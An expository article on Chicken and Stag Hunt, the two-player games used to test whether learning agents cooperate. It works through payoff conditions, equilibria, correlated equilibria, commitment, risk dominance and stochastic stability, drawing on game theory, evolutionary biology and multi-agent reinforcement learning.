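# Chicken and Stag Hunt as tests of cooperation between learning agents

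## The two games and their payoffs

Chicken and Stag Hunt are two-player games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In each game, the players choose separately and simultaneously between a cooperative action and a selfish one, and a table lists what each player receives for every combination of choices. The pair's total payoff is largest in both games when both players cooperate, but players who care only about their own payoff can fail to reach that outcome. In Chicken the obstacle is greed, because a player gets even more by exploiting a cooperative partner. Fear can prevent cooperation in Stag Hunt, because a player who cooperates alone receives the lowest payoff. Biologists, philosophers and political scientists have long used the two games as models of conflict and trust. Machine learning researchers use them to test whether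 agents, programs that act and learn from reward, come to cooperate.

### Where the games came from

In the story behind Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves while the other goes straight loses face and is the "chicken". If neither swerves, both may die. Each driver most wants to go straight while the other swerves. Bertrand Russell, in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959), compared this "sport" to brinkmanship, the cold-war policy of pressing a dispute towards nuclear war in the hope that the other side backs down first.

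Biologists know the same game as hawk-dove. Two animals compete for a resource, such as a territory. A hawk attacks, while a dove only displays and retreats if the other attacks. John Maynard Smith and George Price published an early form of the game in 1973. In an interview, Maynard Smith recalled inventing it in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when "hawks and doves" was a popular phrase. Before their work, game theorists had assumed that players were rational. Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, wrote that in the theory he built with Price "natural selection replaces reason". Animals need not understand the game as long as behaviour with higher payoffs becomes more common, and the same is true of programs that learn by trial and error.

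The story behind Stag Hunt is older than the one behind Chicken, but its mathematical treatment is more recent. In the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), Rousseau imagined early humans hunting a deer together. Each understood that he had to keep his position, but if a hare ran past, he went after it and "worried very little about making his companions lose theirs". In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) pointed out that Rousseau left many details open, such as how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer and whether two hunters might chase the same hare. Skyrms assumed that a hunter can always catch a hare alone, and he set the payoffs at 3 for hunting hare, 4 each for hunting the stag together, and 0 for hunting the stag alone.

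Rousseau's hunter deserts because he gives no thought to the future, but the hunter in the modern game may be perfectly far-sighted and still take the hare because he doubts that his partner will stay. Skyrms found the same structure in David Hume's examples of two men in a rowing boat, where a man who rows alone wastes his effort, and two neighbours who can drain a meadow only if both dig. Stag Hunt is also called the Assurance Game, after a 1967 article by the economist Amartya Sen.

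### Four payoffs and four conditions

Because both players face the same options, four numbers describe either game. Call dove and stag "cooperate", and hawk and hare "defect". A player then receives

- R, the reward, when both cooperate;
- S, the "sucker's" payoff, when it alone cooperates;
- T, the temptation, when it alone defects;
- P, the punishment, when both defect.

The letters come from the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game of this family. In it, each of two suspects gains by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both confess.

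*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives the three games the values below, and much of the later work on learning agents starts from its formulation. It defines a social dilemma as a game that meets four conditions.

1. R > P. Both players prefer cooperating together to defecting together.
2. R > S. A cooperator prefers a partner who cooperates too.
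3. 2R > T + S. Two players who always cooperate earn more than two who take turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both. At least one motive to defect exists. The first inequality is greed: defecting against a cooperator pays more than cooperating with it. The second is fear: against a defector, defecting pays more than cooperating.

| Game | R | S | T | P | 2R and T + S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
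|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 > 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 8 > 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 > 4 | 1 | 1 |

All three games clearly meet the first two conditions, but they meet the fourth in different ways. Chicken has greed without fear, because a hawk facing a dove gets 4 where a second dove would get 3, but against a hawk, yielding gets 1 and fighting gets 0. Stag Hunt has fear without greed. If the partner hunts the stag, joining in gets 4 and hunting a hare gets 3, but if the partner hunts a hare, doing the same gets 1 and waiting for the stag gets 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both greed and fear favour defection. If cooperating gave a higher payoff whatever the partner did, there would be no dilemma to study.

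Greed and fear here refer to differences between payoffs. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, uses the terms only in this sense and states that they do not refer to thought or emotion. This usage suits learning programs well, because a game can involve fear even when the agents playing it have no emotions.

Without the third condition, "cooperate" would be a misleading label. If T in Chicken rises from 4 to 6 and the other payoffs stay the same, two players who take turns being hawk and dove average (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5 each, more than the 3 that two doves get. Taking turns is then the best the pair can do, and an experimenter who counted only mutual dove as success would give a lower score to agents that had learned to do it.

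Biologists' usual version of hawk-dove falls exactly on the boundary, where 2R = T + S. Let V be the value of the resource and C the cost of losing a fight. Two doves share and get V/2 each, a hawk takes V from a dove and leaves it 0, and two hawks each get (V − C)/2 on average, since each wins half the fights. So 2R and T + S both equal V, and the strict inequality fails. They are equal because sharing adds nothing to the resource and only fighting destroys value. In the Chicken matrix of Leibo and colleagues, two doves together get 6 and a mixed pair gets 5, so sharing produces a small surplus. Some authors accept the tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), for example, requires only that R be at least the average of T and S.

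The same formula shows that changing one number can turn Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Fear in hawk-dove is (V − C)/2 − 0, which is negative when the harm from a fight, C, exceeds the value of the prize, V. If C falls below V, fear becomes positive, and a player facing a hawk does better by fighting than by yielding.

Stag Hunt also has variants. In Skyrms's numbers, a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, so T = P. In the matrix of Leibo and colleagues, it is worth 3 to a lone hare hunter but only 1 when both hunt hare, as if they were competing for the same animals. Skyrms allowed for such competition and thought that a small amount left the game's character intact, but a drop from 3 to 1 is not small, and it makes hunting hare a good deal less safe than in the story. *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* (2024) includes the competition in its definition of the game, with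 the strict order R > T > P > S.

### Best replies and equilibria

A best reply is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the partner does. It can be found in a payoff table by holding the partner's action fixed and comparing the player's two payoffs. In the tables below, the first number in each cell goes to the player who chooses the row and the second to the player who chooses the column. Bold marks a payoff from a best reply.

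| Chicken | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | 3, 3 | **1**, **4** |
| Hawk | **4**, **1** | 0, 0 |

| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | **4**, **4** | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | **1**, **1** |

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, **4** |
| Defect | **4**, 0 | **1**, **1** |

A cell with both numbers in bold is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Chicken has two such cells, each with one hawk and one dove. Stag Hunt also has two, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only mutual defection. (Chicken and Stag Hunt each have a further equilibrium in which the players choose at random with fixed probabilities.)

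Greed and fear fully determine a player's best replies. Greed means that defecting is the best reply to a cooperator, and fear means that defecting is the best reply to a defector. With greed alone, the best reply is the opposite of the partner's action, and with fear alone, it is to match the partner's action. With both, the best reply is to defect whatever the partner does.

So a failure to cooperate means something different in each game. In Chicken, two doves are not at an equilibrium, and an agent that keeps improving its own payoff will switch to hawk if the other steadily plays dove. If two such agents both keep playing dove, something other than the payoffs in the table must explain it. In Stag Hunt, two agents hunting stag have no reason to change, but that doesn't explain how they both came to hunt stag. Two agents that keep hunting hare earn a total of 2 instead of a possible 8,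 and neither can fix this by switching alone.

Chicken and Stag Hunt suit the study of learning better than the Prisoner's Dilemma does, at least in a single round, because they have more than one equilibrium. The single-round Prisoner's Dilemma has only one, so theory predicts the same outcome whatever the players believe. When a game has several, the rational choice depends on beliefs about the other player, as Skyrms put it for Stag Hunt. Agents that begin with no beliefs have to reach an outcome through experience, and how they learn helps determine which one they reach.

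### From a table to a world

An agent in these experiments usually doesn't see the payoff table. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In the simplest experiments it chooses between two actions, cooperate and defect, while in others it has to carry out its choice by moving around.

Stag Hunt can be played on a gridworld, a board of squares, with a stag on one square and two hares elsewhere. Two agents each move one square at a time or stand still. An agent that reaches a hare gets 3. If both agents reach the stag, they get 4 each, but an agent alone with the stag gets nothing. No single move counts as hunting the stag, because a step to the left may lead towards the stag or towards a hare. Cooperation therefore has to be a property of the agent's policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. One policy is to walk to the stag and wait,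 and another is to walk to the nearest hare.

The mathematical name for such a setting is a Markov game. It consists of a set of states (here, where the agents and animals are), the actions open to each player, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and both players' actions, and a reward for each player at every step. Each player may observe only part of the state. The payoff to player *i* is the expected sum of its rewards over time,

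$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_i(t)\right],$$

where $r_i(t)$ is the reward at step *t* and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A payoff matrix is the special case with a single state that both players see in full.

Discounting alone can change which game the agents are in. Suppose γ is 0.9 and each agent is two steps from a hare and four steps from the stag. The hare is worth 3 × 0.9² = 2.43 and the shared stag 4 × 0.9⁴ = 2.62, so the stag is better with a willing partner. If the stag is two steps further away, its value falls to 2.13, and the hare is worth more even when the partner is certain to help. The undiscounted rewards are unchanged, but R is now below P, so the game is no longer a Stag Hunt.

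In a spatial game, the players' choices are also not strictly simultaneous. An agent that sees its partner turn towards a hare can turn too, before it has lost much. Leibo and colleagues listed this among the features of real dilemmas that a matrix leaves out, along with cooperation that can come in degrees.

Most agents in this field are independent learners. Each learns from its own reward and treats the other agent as part of the environment, like the walls or the hares. Leibo and colleagues described this as a form of bounded rationality, since neither agent reasons about how the other is learning. Because the partner is also learning, each agent's environment keeps changing. Early in training, when the partner wanders mostly at random, waiting beside the stag usually earns nothing, so the agent becomes less likely to wait there, even if the partner could later have learned to come.

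### What a test game is for

The psychologist Anatol Rapoport (1963) treated formal games as tools for probing behavior in *Formal Games as Probing Tools for Investigating Behavior Motivated by Trust and Suspicion*. A small game is useful as a probe because anyone can work out its equilibria beforehand. If agents reach a different outcome, the payoffs alone cannot explain it, and the experimenter can check whether the learning rule or the difficulty of the task contributed.

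The method is as old as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, wanted to know whether people would learn to reach what is now called the Nash equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they had two colleagues play a game with the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times, and the players did not defect in every round. John Nash, who read a draft, objected that this did not show that defecting in a single round is irrational. A hundred rounds with the same partner make a different game, and people cannot be expected to reason backwards through all of them.

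Repetition can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, as an example from Skyrms shows. The one-round payoffs are R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2, and each round leads to another with probability 0.6, so a match lasts 2.5 rounds on average. Each player either always defects, or cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for good. Two conditional cooperators earn an average of 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 each, and two constant defectors earn 2 × 2.5 = 5 each. When the two kinds meet, the defector gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an average total of 7, while its partner gets 1 and then 2 a round, for an average total of 4. These totals, R = 7.5, T = 7, P = 5 and S = 4, are the payoffs of a Stag Hunt. Agents that settle on cooperation in this game have reached one of its equilibria, but an experimenter who looked only at the one-round payoffs would think they had departed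 from theory.

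## Why Chicken favours one hawk and one dove

In each of Chicken's two equilibria without randomness, the hawk gets 4 and the dove gets 1. Two doves would earn more in total, but a player who switches to hawk against a dove gains 1, and if it cares only about its own payoff, it ignores the 2 that the other player loses.

Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields, and because the game is symmetric, the payoffs give no reason to pick one over the other. *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021) gives the example of haggling, where each side can insist on a better price or accept a worse one to close the deal. If both expect the other to give in, both insist and they may lose the deal. If each wrongly expects the other to insist, both give in and, with the payoffs above, earn 3 each, which is more than the 2.5 that a hawk and a dove average.

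### Choosing at random

Chicken has one more equilibrium, a symmetric one in which each player chooses dove half the time. If the partner plays dove with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p for playing dove and 4p for playing hawk. Hawk has the higher payoff when p is above 1/2 and the lower payoff when p is below it. At p = 1/2 the two payoffs are equal, so neither player can gain by changing. All four outcomes are then equally likely, so each player's expected payoff is (3 + 1 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2, and a quarter of meetings end with two hawks.

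For any Chicken matrix, the equilibrium probability of dove is

$$p = \frac{S-P}{(S-P)+(T-R)}.$$

T − R is greed, and S − P is what a player saves by yielding to a hawk. The formula implies that a worse crash can leave both players better off, because they yield more often. If P falls from 0 to −2, p rises to 3/4, only one meeting in sixteen ends with two hawks, and each player expects a payoff of 2.5 instead of 2.

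Raising the loser's payoff also makes two hawks less likely to meet. If S rises from 1 to 2, p becomes 2/3 and two hawks meet one time in nine. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2005), in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory*, reached the same conclusion from a model of two countries that can each mobilise over disputed land. Limiting the winner's gain reduces the risk of war, but raising the loser's payoff is equally important.

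It may seem strange for a player to decide something important by tossing a coin. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, pointed out that a player gains nothing directly from its own randomness, which serves only to keep the other player from deviating. He preferred to assume that each player makes a definite choice and to read p as a measure of the other player's uncertainty about it.

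### Hawks and doves in a population

Biologists give the probabilities yet another meaning, as shares of a population. In their version of the game, V is the value of the prize and C the cost of losing a fight. If a share h of the population are hawks, then on average

- a hawk earns h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V;
- a dove earns (1 − h)V/2.

Hawks and doves do equally well when the fraction of hawks, h, is V/C. With fewer hawks, hawks do better than doves and become more common, and with more hawks they do worse. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, noted that the same mix can arise in two ways. Every animal may fight with probability V/C, or a fraction V/C of the animals may always fight while the rest never do. An observer who only counted fights would have trouble telling the two apart.

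When V = 4 and C = 8, half the animals are hawks, a quarter of contests are fights, and the average payoff is 1, half that of an all-dove population. *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchy* (2021) gives the average payoff in general as (1 − V/C)(V/2), which rises with C. If the harm from injury doubles, so that C = 16, only a quarter of the animals are hawks and the average payoff rises to 1.5.

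When V exceeds C, the formula gives a hawk share above 1, which is impossible. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma, and everyone fights. For example, V = 4 and C = 2 give T = 4, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.

An equilibrium also has to survive newcomers who behave differently. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) requires the strategy to earn more than any alternative does against an opponent using the strategy. If the two tie, the strategy must earn more than the alternative does against an opponent using the alternative.

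With the Chicken payoffs used earlier, a rare hawk can invade an all-dove population because it gets 4 while the doves get 3, and a rare dove can invade an all-hawk population because it gets 1 while the hawks get 0. Against players who choose dove half the time, every strategy earns 2, so stability depends on the second comparison, which is how well residents and mutants each do against mutants. If a mutant plays dove with probability q, residents earn 1/2 + 3q against mutants, and mutants earn 5q − 2q² against each other. The difference is 2(q − 1/2)², which is positive unless q is exactly 1/2, so the half-and-half strategy is stable.

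In hawk-dove, the pairs with one hawk and one dove are equilibria in pure strategies, meaning fixed choices without randomness. The encyclopedia entry states that the game has no such equilibrium, which is true only if both players must use the same strategy. A single population can't adopt one of these pairs as its common rule if its members can't tell which role is theirs. A single policy that plays both seats and can't tell them apart has the same problem.

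### Letting a cue decide

A visible difference between the players can settle who plays hawk and who plays dove, even if it has nothing to do with the prize. Maynard Smith and Parker considered a contest between the discoverer of a resource and a latecomer, who are equally strong and want the resource equally. The players can follow the rule of fighting if they came first and retreating if they came second. Maynard Smith called this strategy "bourgeois" because it respects ownership.

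Suppose each player comes first half the time, and the rule is to play hawk when first and dove when second. In the Chicken matrix, two players who follow this rule never fight, and each averages (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. Someone who always plays hawk against a rule-follower gets 4 when first and 0 when second, an average of 2. Someone who always plays dove gets 3 when first and 1 when second, which also averages 2. The rule is stable because no alternative does better against a player who follows it.

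The half-and-half strategy is no longer stable once the cue exists. Players who follow the cue and players who choose at random both earn 2 against a random player. Against a player who follows the cue, a random player still earns 2, but another player who follows the cue earns 2.5. Following the cue can therefore spread even if few players do it at first.

The opposite rule, under which the latecomer fights and the discoverer retreats, works equally well in the matrix. Both players only need to use the same rule and read the cue correctly. If each player independently mistakes its role one time in ten, both will fight in 9% of meetings.

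Gilbert's experiment on swallowtail butterflies, reported by Maynard Smith and Parker, deliberately created such a conflict. A male that holds a hilltop normally drives off a newcomer without a long fight. Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks, keeping each in darkness on the other's days. When he released both on the same day, they fought for a long time and damaged each other before one gave way. Both had owned the hilltop, so ownership no longer determined which male would retreat.

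Kummer tested the cue on hamadryas baboons. He gave a male fifteen minutes to bond with an unfamiliar female while a second male watched. The second male then avoided a conflict. Later, Kummer reversed the males' roles with another female, and again the one who arrived first kept her. A difference in strength can't explain both results. Maynard Smith and Parker conceded that the owner may have had slightly more at stake because he had already spent effort on the bond, and they doubted that any real cue is completely unrelated to strength or to the value of winning.

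Real cues often do carry such information. If owners have more to gain than intruders, a rule that owners fight is still stable, but a rule that owners retreat can be stable too. Maynard Smith and Parker called the second rule "paradoxical" and thought it unlikely in nature. In one of their models, a population that begins by ignoring the difference between owners and intruders can evolve the rule that owners fight but not the paradoxical one.

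People can settle on a rule by noticing the same thing. In an example from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, a tiny difference in payoffs may lead two countries to expect that the one with more to gain will mobilise. The economist Thomas Schelling thought that formal analysis alone could not predict which differences people would treat as decisive, and compared the attempt to proving that a joke is funny.

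### Signals that only one player sees

A cue both players can see never gets them more than 2.5 each on average in a single round, because it can only direct them to one of the equilibria. Aumann showed that they can do better if each sees only part of the signal. In his scheme, a random device picks an outcome and tells each player only its own suggested action. If neither player can gain by ignoring its suggestion while the other follows theirs, the scheme is a *correlated equilibrium*.

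The device picks dove-dove, hawk-dove or dove-hawk, each with probability 1/3. If both players follow its choice, each has an expected payoff of (3 + 4 + 1)/3 = 8/3, or about 2.67.

A player who receives "hawk" wants to obey. It knows that the other has received "dove", so it gets 4 by obeying and 3 by disobeying. For a player who receives "dove", the other is equally likely to have received "dove" or "hawk". Obeying gives an average of (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and playing hawk instead gives (4 + 0)/2 = 2, so the player is indifferent between obeying and disobeying.

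The scheme depends on this ignorance. A player who found out that the device had picked dove-dove would switch to hawk and get 4. A player who receives "dove" obeys only because the other may have received "hawk", and this limits how often the device can pick dove-dove. Let x be the probability of dove-dove and y the probability of each outcome with one hawk. A player who receives "dove" will obey only if 3x + y is at least 4x, so y must be at least x. Since x + 2y = 1, x can be at most 1/3. The highest payoff that a correlated equilibrium can give both players in this matrix is therefore 8/3. If the device picks dove-dove slightly less often, with x = 0.3, the players strictly prefer to obey and still average 2.65.

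In Aumann's example, the payoffs are R = 6, S = 2, T = 7 and P = 0. The same three outcomes with equal probabilities give each player an expected payoff of 5, compared with 14/3 in the random equilibrium. A player who receives "dove" expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from disobeying, so the incentive to obey is stronger than in the Chicken matrix above.

Players can reach a correlated equilibrium without anyone deliberately sending them suggestions. Aumann's main theorem assumes that players start with the same probabilities for every possible state of the world and then learn different things. If it is common knowledge that each player chooses its best action given what it knows, the pattern of their choices is a correlated equilibrium. Any private information that happens to be related to the other player's can therefore serve as the device.

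### Taking turns

Players who meet repeatedly can take turns as hawk without an outside signal, and each then averages 2.5. Neither gains by breaking the pattern in any round, since the hawk would get 3 instead of 4 and the dove 0 instead of 1. They must agree on who plays hawk first. Two identical players can choose at random until one plays hawk and the other dove, which takes two rounds on average, and then alternate, using their own history as the cue.

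Two doves get 3 each per round, a higher total than the 4 and 1 that a hawk and a dove get. But either dove could get 4 by switching to hawk, so the players need a threat to sustain mutual dove. Suppose that a player who switches must then play dove against a hawk in every later round. It gains 1 at once, then loses 2 per round because it gets 1 instead of 3. If each round leads to another with probability δ, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). The threat works when 2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, that is, when δ is at least 1/3. The player who carries out the threat gets 4 per round instead of 3, so it has an incentive to do so.

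| How the pair plays | Average payoff to each | Meetings of two hawks | Equilibrium of a single round? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chooses at random | 2 | 25% | Yes |
| Taking turns, or a cue both can see | 2.5 | None | Yes, in every round |
| Private suggestions, 1/3 each | 2.67 | None | Yes, but only just |
| Both always dove | 3 | None | No |

How often two agents play hawk is a poor measure of how well they are doing as a pair. Two agents that take turns playing hawk each play it half the time, and so do two that choose between hawk and dove at random with equal probability. An experimenter has to look at which actions occur together, or at the payoffs.

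Mutual dove has the highest payoff, at the bottom of the table, only because 2R exceeds T + S in the matrix of Leibo and colleagues. When T is 6 instead of 4, taking turns gives a higher payoff than "always dove", and players also lose more when they fail to coordinate. Players who choose at random then play dove only a quarter of the time and expect 1.5 each instead of 2.

In the standard V and C game, where 2R equals T + S, two bourgeois players average V/2 each, the same as two doves. A University of Maryland lecture slide lists the payoffs for all three strategies. A hawk averages (3V − C)/4 against a bourgeois opponent, which is less than V/2 whenever V is below C. In this version of the game, a visible cue achieves as much as cooperation could, and private suggestions would not improve the result.

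### Commitment

A player can also settle who yields by making itself unable to yield. If one driver visibly disables its own steering wheel, the other can swerve and get 1 or crash and get 0, so it swerves. The committed driver gets 4, twice what it would expect from choosing at random.

Schelling analysed such tactics in 1956. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences described some of his cases, including a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops and a politician who makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. A commitment that is easy to reverse won't win large concessions. The other player must also learn of the commitment before choosing. Against a partner who has not noticed it and still chooses at random, a committed hawk earns 4 × 1/2 = 2 on average, no more than before.

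The advantage of committing to hawk disappears if both players can commit. Suppose each decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to bind itself to hawk, and that they choose at random as before if neither does. Two committed players get 0 each. A committed player facing an uncommitted one gets 4 and leaves it 1, and two uncommitted players expect 2 each. These payoffs again have greed without fear, so the players now compete over who commits instead of who yields. If the other player holds back with probability q, committing gives an expected payoff of 4q and holding back gives 1 + q, which are equal at q = 1/3. Each player therefore commits two times in three and expects only 4/3. Nearly half of all meetings (17 in 36) now end with two hawks.

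A conditional commitment can do better for both players. In the Academy's example, one country can commit to mobilise if and only if the other does, and the other sees this before it acts. With the Chicken payoffs, the second player gets 3 by playing dove and 0 by playing hawk, so both play dove. Without the commitment, the threat to retaliate would be hard to believe, because the first player gets 0 by retaliating and 1 by yielding. Retaliation need not be certain. If its probability is r, playing hawk gives the second player an expected 4(1 − r), which is no more than the 3 from playing dove when r is at least 1/4. The weakness of this solution is that a player who could choose any commitment would rather commit to hawk unconditionally and get 4.

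Animals that can react during a fight may reach a similar peace without committing themselves in advance. Maynard Smith and Price allowed such reactions in their 1973 model and concluded that the stable strategy was to display and to attack only if attacked. Gale and Eaves later found another stable outcome in the same model, a mixture of hawks and "bullies". Bullies attack but retreat if the opponent fights back. According to Maynard Smith and Parker, which of the two outcomes evolves depends on how the species' ancestors behaved.

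## Why Stag Hunt has a good equilibrium and a safe one

Players of Chicken prefer different equilibria, but in Stag Hunt both prefer stag-stag to hare-hare, so they have nothing to bargain over. The only obstacle to stag-stag is each player's doubt that the other will hunt stag.

Two stag hunters, unlike two doves, need no threat to keep them cooperating. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) pointed out in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that letting players react to past rounds cannot create a better equilibrium, because the best outcome is already an equilibrium of a single round. Commitment helps both players in Stag Hunt, whereas in Chicken it favours the player who makes it. If one player visibly commits to stag, its partner gets 4 by hunting stag and 3 by hunting hare, so both hunt stag and get 4.

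### How sure a hunter must be

Let p be the probability that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag then pays pR + (1 − p)S on average, and hunting hare pays pT + (1 − p)P. Stag is better when

$$p(R-T) > (1-p)(P-S).$$

R − T is what a hunter loses by taking the hare while the partner waits at the stag, and P − S is what it loses by waiting there alone. The two sides are equal at the threshold

$$p^* = \frac{P-S}{(R-T)+(P-S)}.$$

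With the payoffs of Leibo and colleagues, both losses are 1, so p* is 1/2. Suppose instead that a shared stag is worth 5, a hare is always worth 2, and a lone stag hunter gets −5, perhaps because the stag injures it. Then p* = 7/(3 + 7) = 0.7, and a hunter who is 65% sure that its partner will hunt the stag should still take the hare. In Skyrms's version of the game, where the same three payoffs are 4, 3 and 0, the threshold is 3/4.

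The game has a third equilibrium, in which both players hunt stag with probability p* and neither can gain by changing strategy. The formula for p* is the same as in Chicken, but with the signs of both differences reversed. This equilibrium is stable in Chicken but unstable in Stag Hunt, because when one player becomes more likely to hunt stag, stag becomes more attractive to the other, so a small departure from p* grows.

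So p* is a threshold of confidence, and a poor forecast of how often people will hunt stag. If a shared stag in the harsher game rises in value from 5 to 10, p* falls from 0.7 to 0.47. This makes sense for a threshold, because hunters need less confidence in each other when the stag is worth more, but as a forecast it would mean they hunt a more valuable stag less often. Peysakhovich and Lerer described players who choose the best reply to what they expect and then adjust their expectations to what they see. If both start out expecting the other to hunt stag with a probability above p*, they end up hunting stag, and if both start below it, they end up hunting hare. If one starts above p* and the other below, the outcome depends on how they learn.

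### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced two ways of ranking equilibria in 1988. An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if it gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. In Stag Hunt, stag-stag is always payoff-dominant. An equilibrium is *risk-dominant* if its action is the better reply to a partner who chooses each action with probability 1/2. Stag is therefore risk-dominant when p* is below 1/2, or equivalently when R + S is greater than T + P, and hare is risk-dominant when p* is above 1/2.

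In the harsher game, if the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, hunting stag yields (5 − 5)/2 = 0 on average and hunting hare yields 2, so the equilibrium in which both hunt hare is risk-dominant. In the matrix of Leibo and colleagues, both actions yield 2 on average, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant.

A safe action is not always risk-dominant. If the lone hunter in the harsher game gets 1 instead of −5, p* drops to 1/4 and stag becomes risk-dominant, although hare is still the only action with a guaranteed payoff. Papers often call hare "the risk-dominant equilibrium" as if that were part of the game's definition. Peysakhovich and Lerer did so, and then ran experiments in which a shared stag was worth 2, a hare was worth 1, and the lone hunter's payoff g varied. With those payoffs, p* = (1 − g)/(2 − g), so hare is risk-dominant (p* > 1/2) only if g is negative.

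One of their footnotes also reverses the definition, calling hunting stag risk-dominant when p* is above 1/2. The condition should be p* below 1/2, because a high p* means that a hunter needs a lot of confidence that the other will hunt stag before it does so itself. The same footnote correctly adds that the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger basin of attraction, which for stag is the range of beliefs from p* to 1.

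Harsanyi and Selten thought that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium over the risk-dominant one when the two differ. Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and favored the risk-dominant equilibrium instead. By then other theorists had published two quite different arguments for risk dominance.

### Rare mistakes in a population

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a population whose members usually move towards the more successful action but occasionally make mistakes, or "mutations". Peyton Young published a related model in the same year. In both models, the population tends towards the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run.

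A group of ten players in the harsher game (5, 2 and −5) shows why. In each round, every player picks one action to use against all nine others, choosing whatever would have been the best reply to the others' choices in the previous round. Without mistakes, the group quickly settles on all stag or all hare and stays there. In a second version, each player does the opposite of what the rule prescribes one time in ten.

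When everyone is hunting stag, three mistakes in the same round are enough to move the whole group to hare. The other seven players each see only six of nine others hunting stag, which is less than 70%, so they switch to hare, and the three who erred follow a round later. Three or more mistakes coincide about once in 14 rounds. Returning from all hare to all stag takes eight mistakes at once, which happens about once in 2.7 million rounds. The group therefore spends almost all its time hunting hare, whatever it did at the start. As mistakes become rarer, the share of time spent on hare approaches 100%. Game theorists call an outcome *stochastically stable* if its share of the time stays above zero in this limit.

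We can infer little from the argument about how long the wait will be. In a population of 100, 30 players must make mistakes in the same round for the population to leave the all-stag equilibrium. With the same error rate, that happens about once in 40 million rounds. Anyone who watched such a population for a few thousand rounds would see whichever equilibrium it reached first.

The outcome also depends on who plays whom. Suppose the 100 players stand in a circle and each plays only its two neighbours. One neighbour who hunts hare is now half of a player's opponents, which makes hare the best reply whenever p* is above 1/2. If two adjacent players hunt hare by mistake in the same round, each makes hare the other's best reply, and hare hunting spreads by one player on each side per round. After 49 rounds nobody hunts stag, even without further mistakes.

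If players revise their choices by copying whoever earned the most, instead of working out a best reply, the payoff-dominant equilibrium may be the one that lasts.

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, questioned the assumption that mistakes are equally likely in every state. If mistakes are experiments, players who all hunt hare might make them in the hope of a higher payoff, while players who all hunt stag have no reason to, because they already earn the most the game can give.

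Their example has R = 8, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 6, so p* is 0.6 and equal mistake rates favour hare. They then set the mistake rate to ε when many players hunt hare and to ε to the power *a* when most hunt stag. In a large population, stag wins if *a* is above 3/2. At *a* = 3/2, a mistake rate of 1 in 100 near hare corresponds to 1 in 1,000 near stag, and 1 in 10,000 corresponds to 1 in a million. The ratio between the two rates has to grow as mistakes become rarer, so a fixed tenfold difference would not be enough.

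Bergin and Lipman proved more generally that any long-run outcome possible without mistakes can also be approximated with small mistake rates, if one can choose how those rates vary. Though they did not insist that their own pattern of mistakes was the right one, they argued that theorists had no account of why mistakes happen, and so no grounds for assuming equal rates.

Learning programs sometimes make mistakes at a rate that does not depend on how well they are doing. Leibo and colleagues trained agents that chose a random action with a probability that fell from 1 to 0.1 on a fixed schedule. But the model does not carry over directly, because a random step in a gridworld is not a switch from stag to hare.

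### Slightly uncertain payoffs

van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, arrived at risk dominance without any mistakes or long waits. In a *global game*, chance draws the payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player sees them with a small private error. For games with two players and two actions, they showed that as the error shrinks to nothing, players who rule out bad strategies step by step must choose the risk-dominant action.

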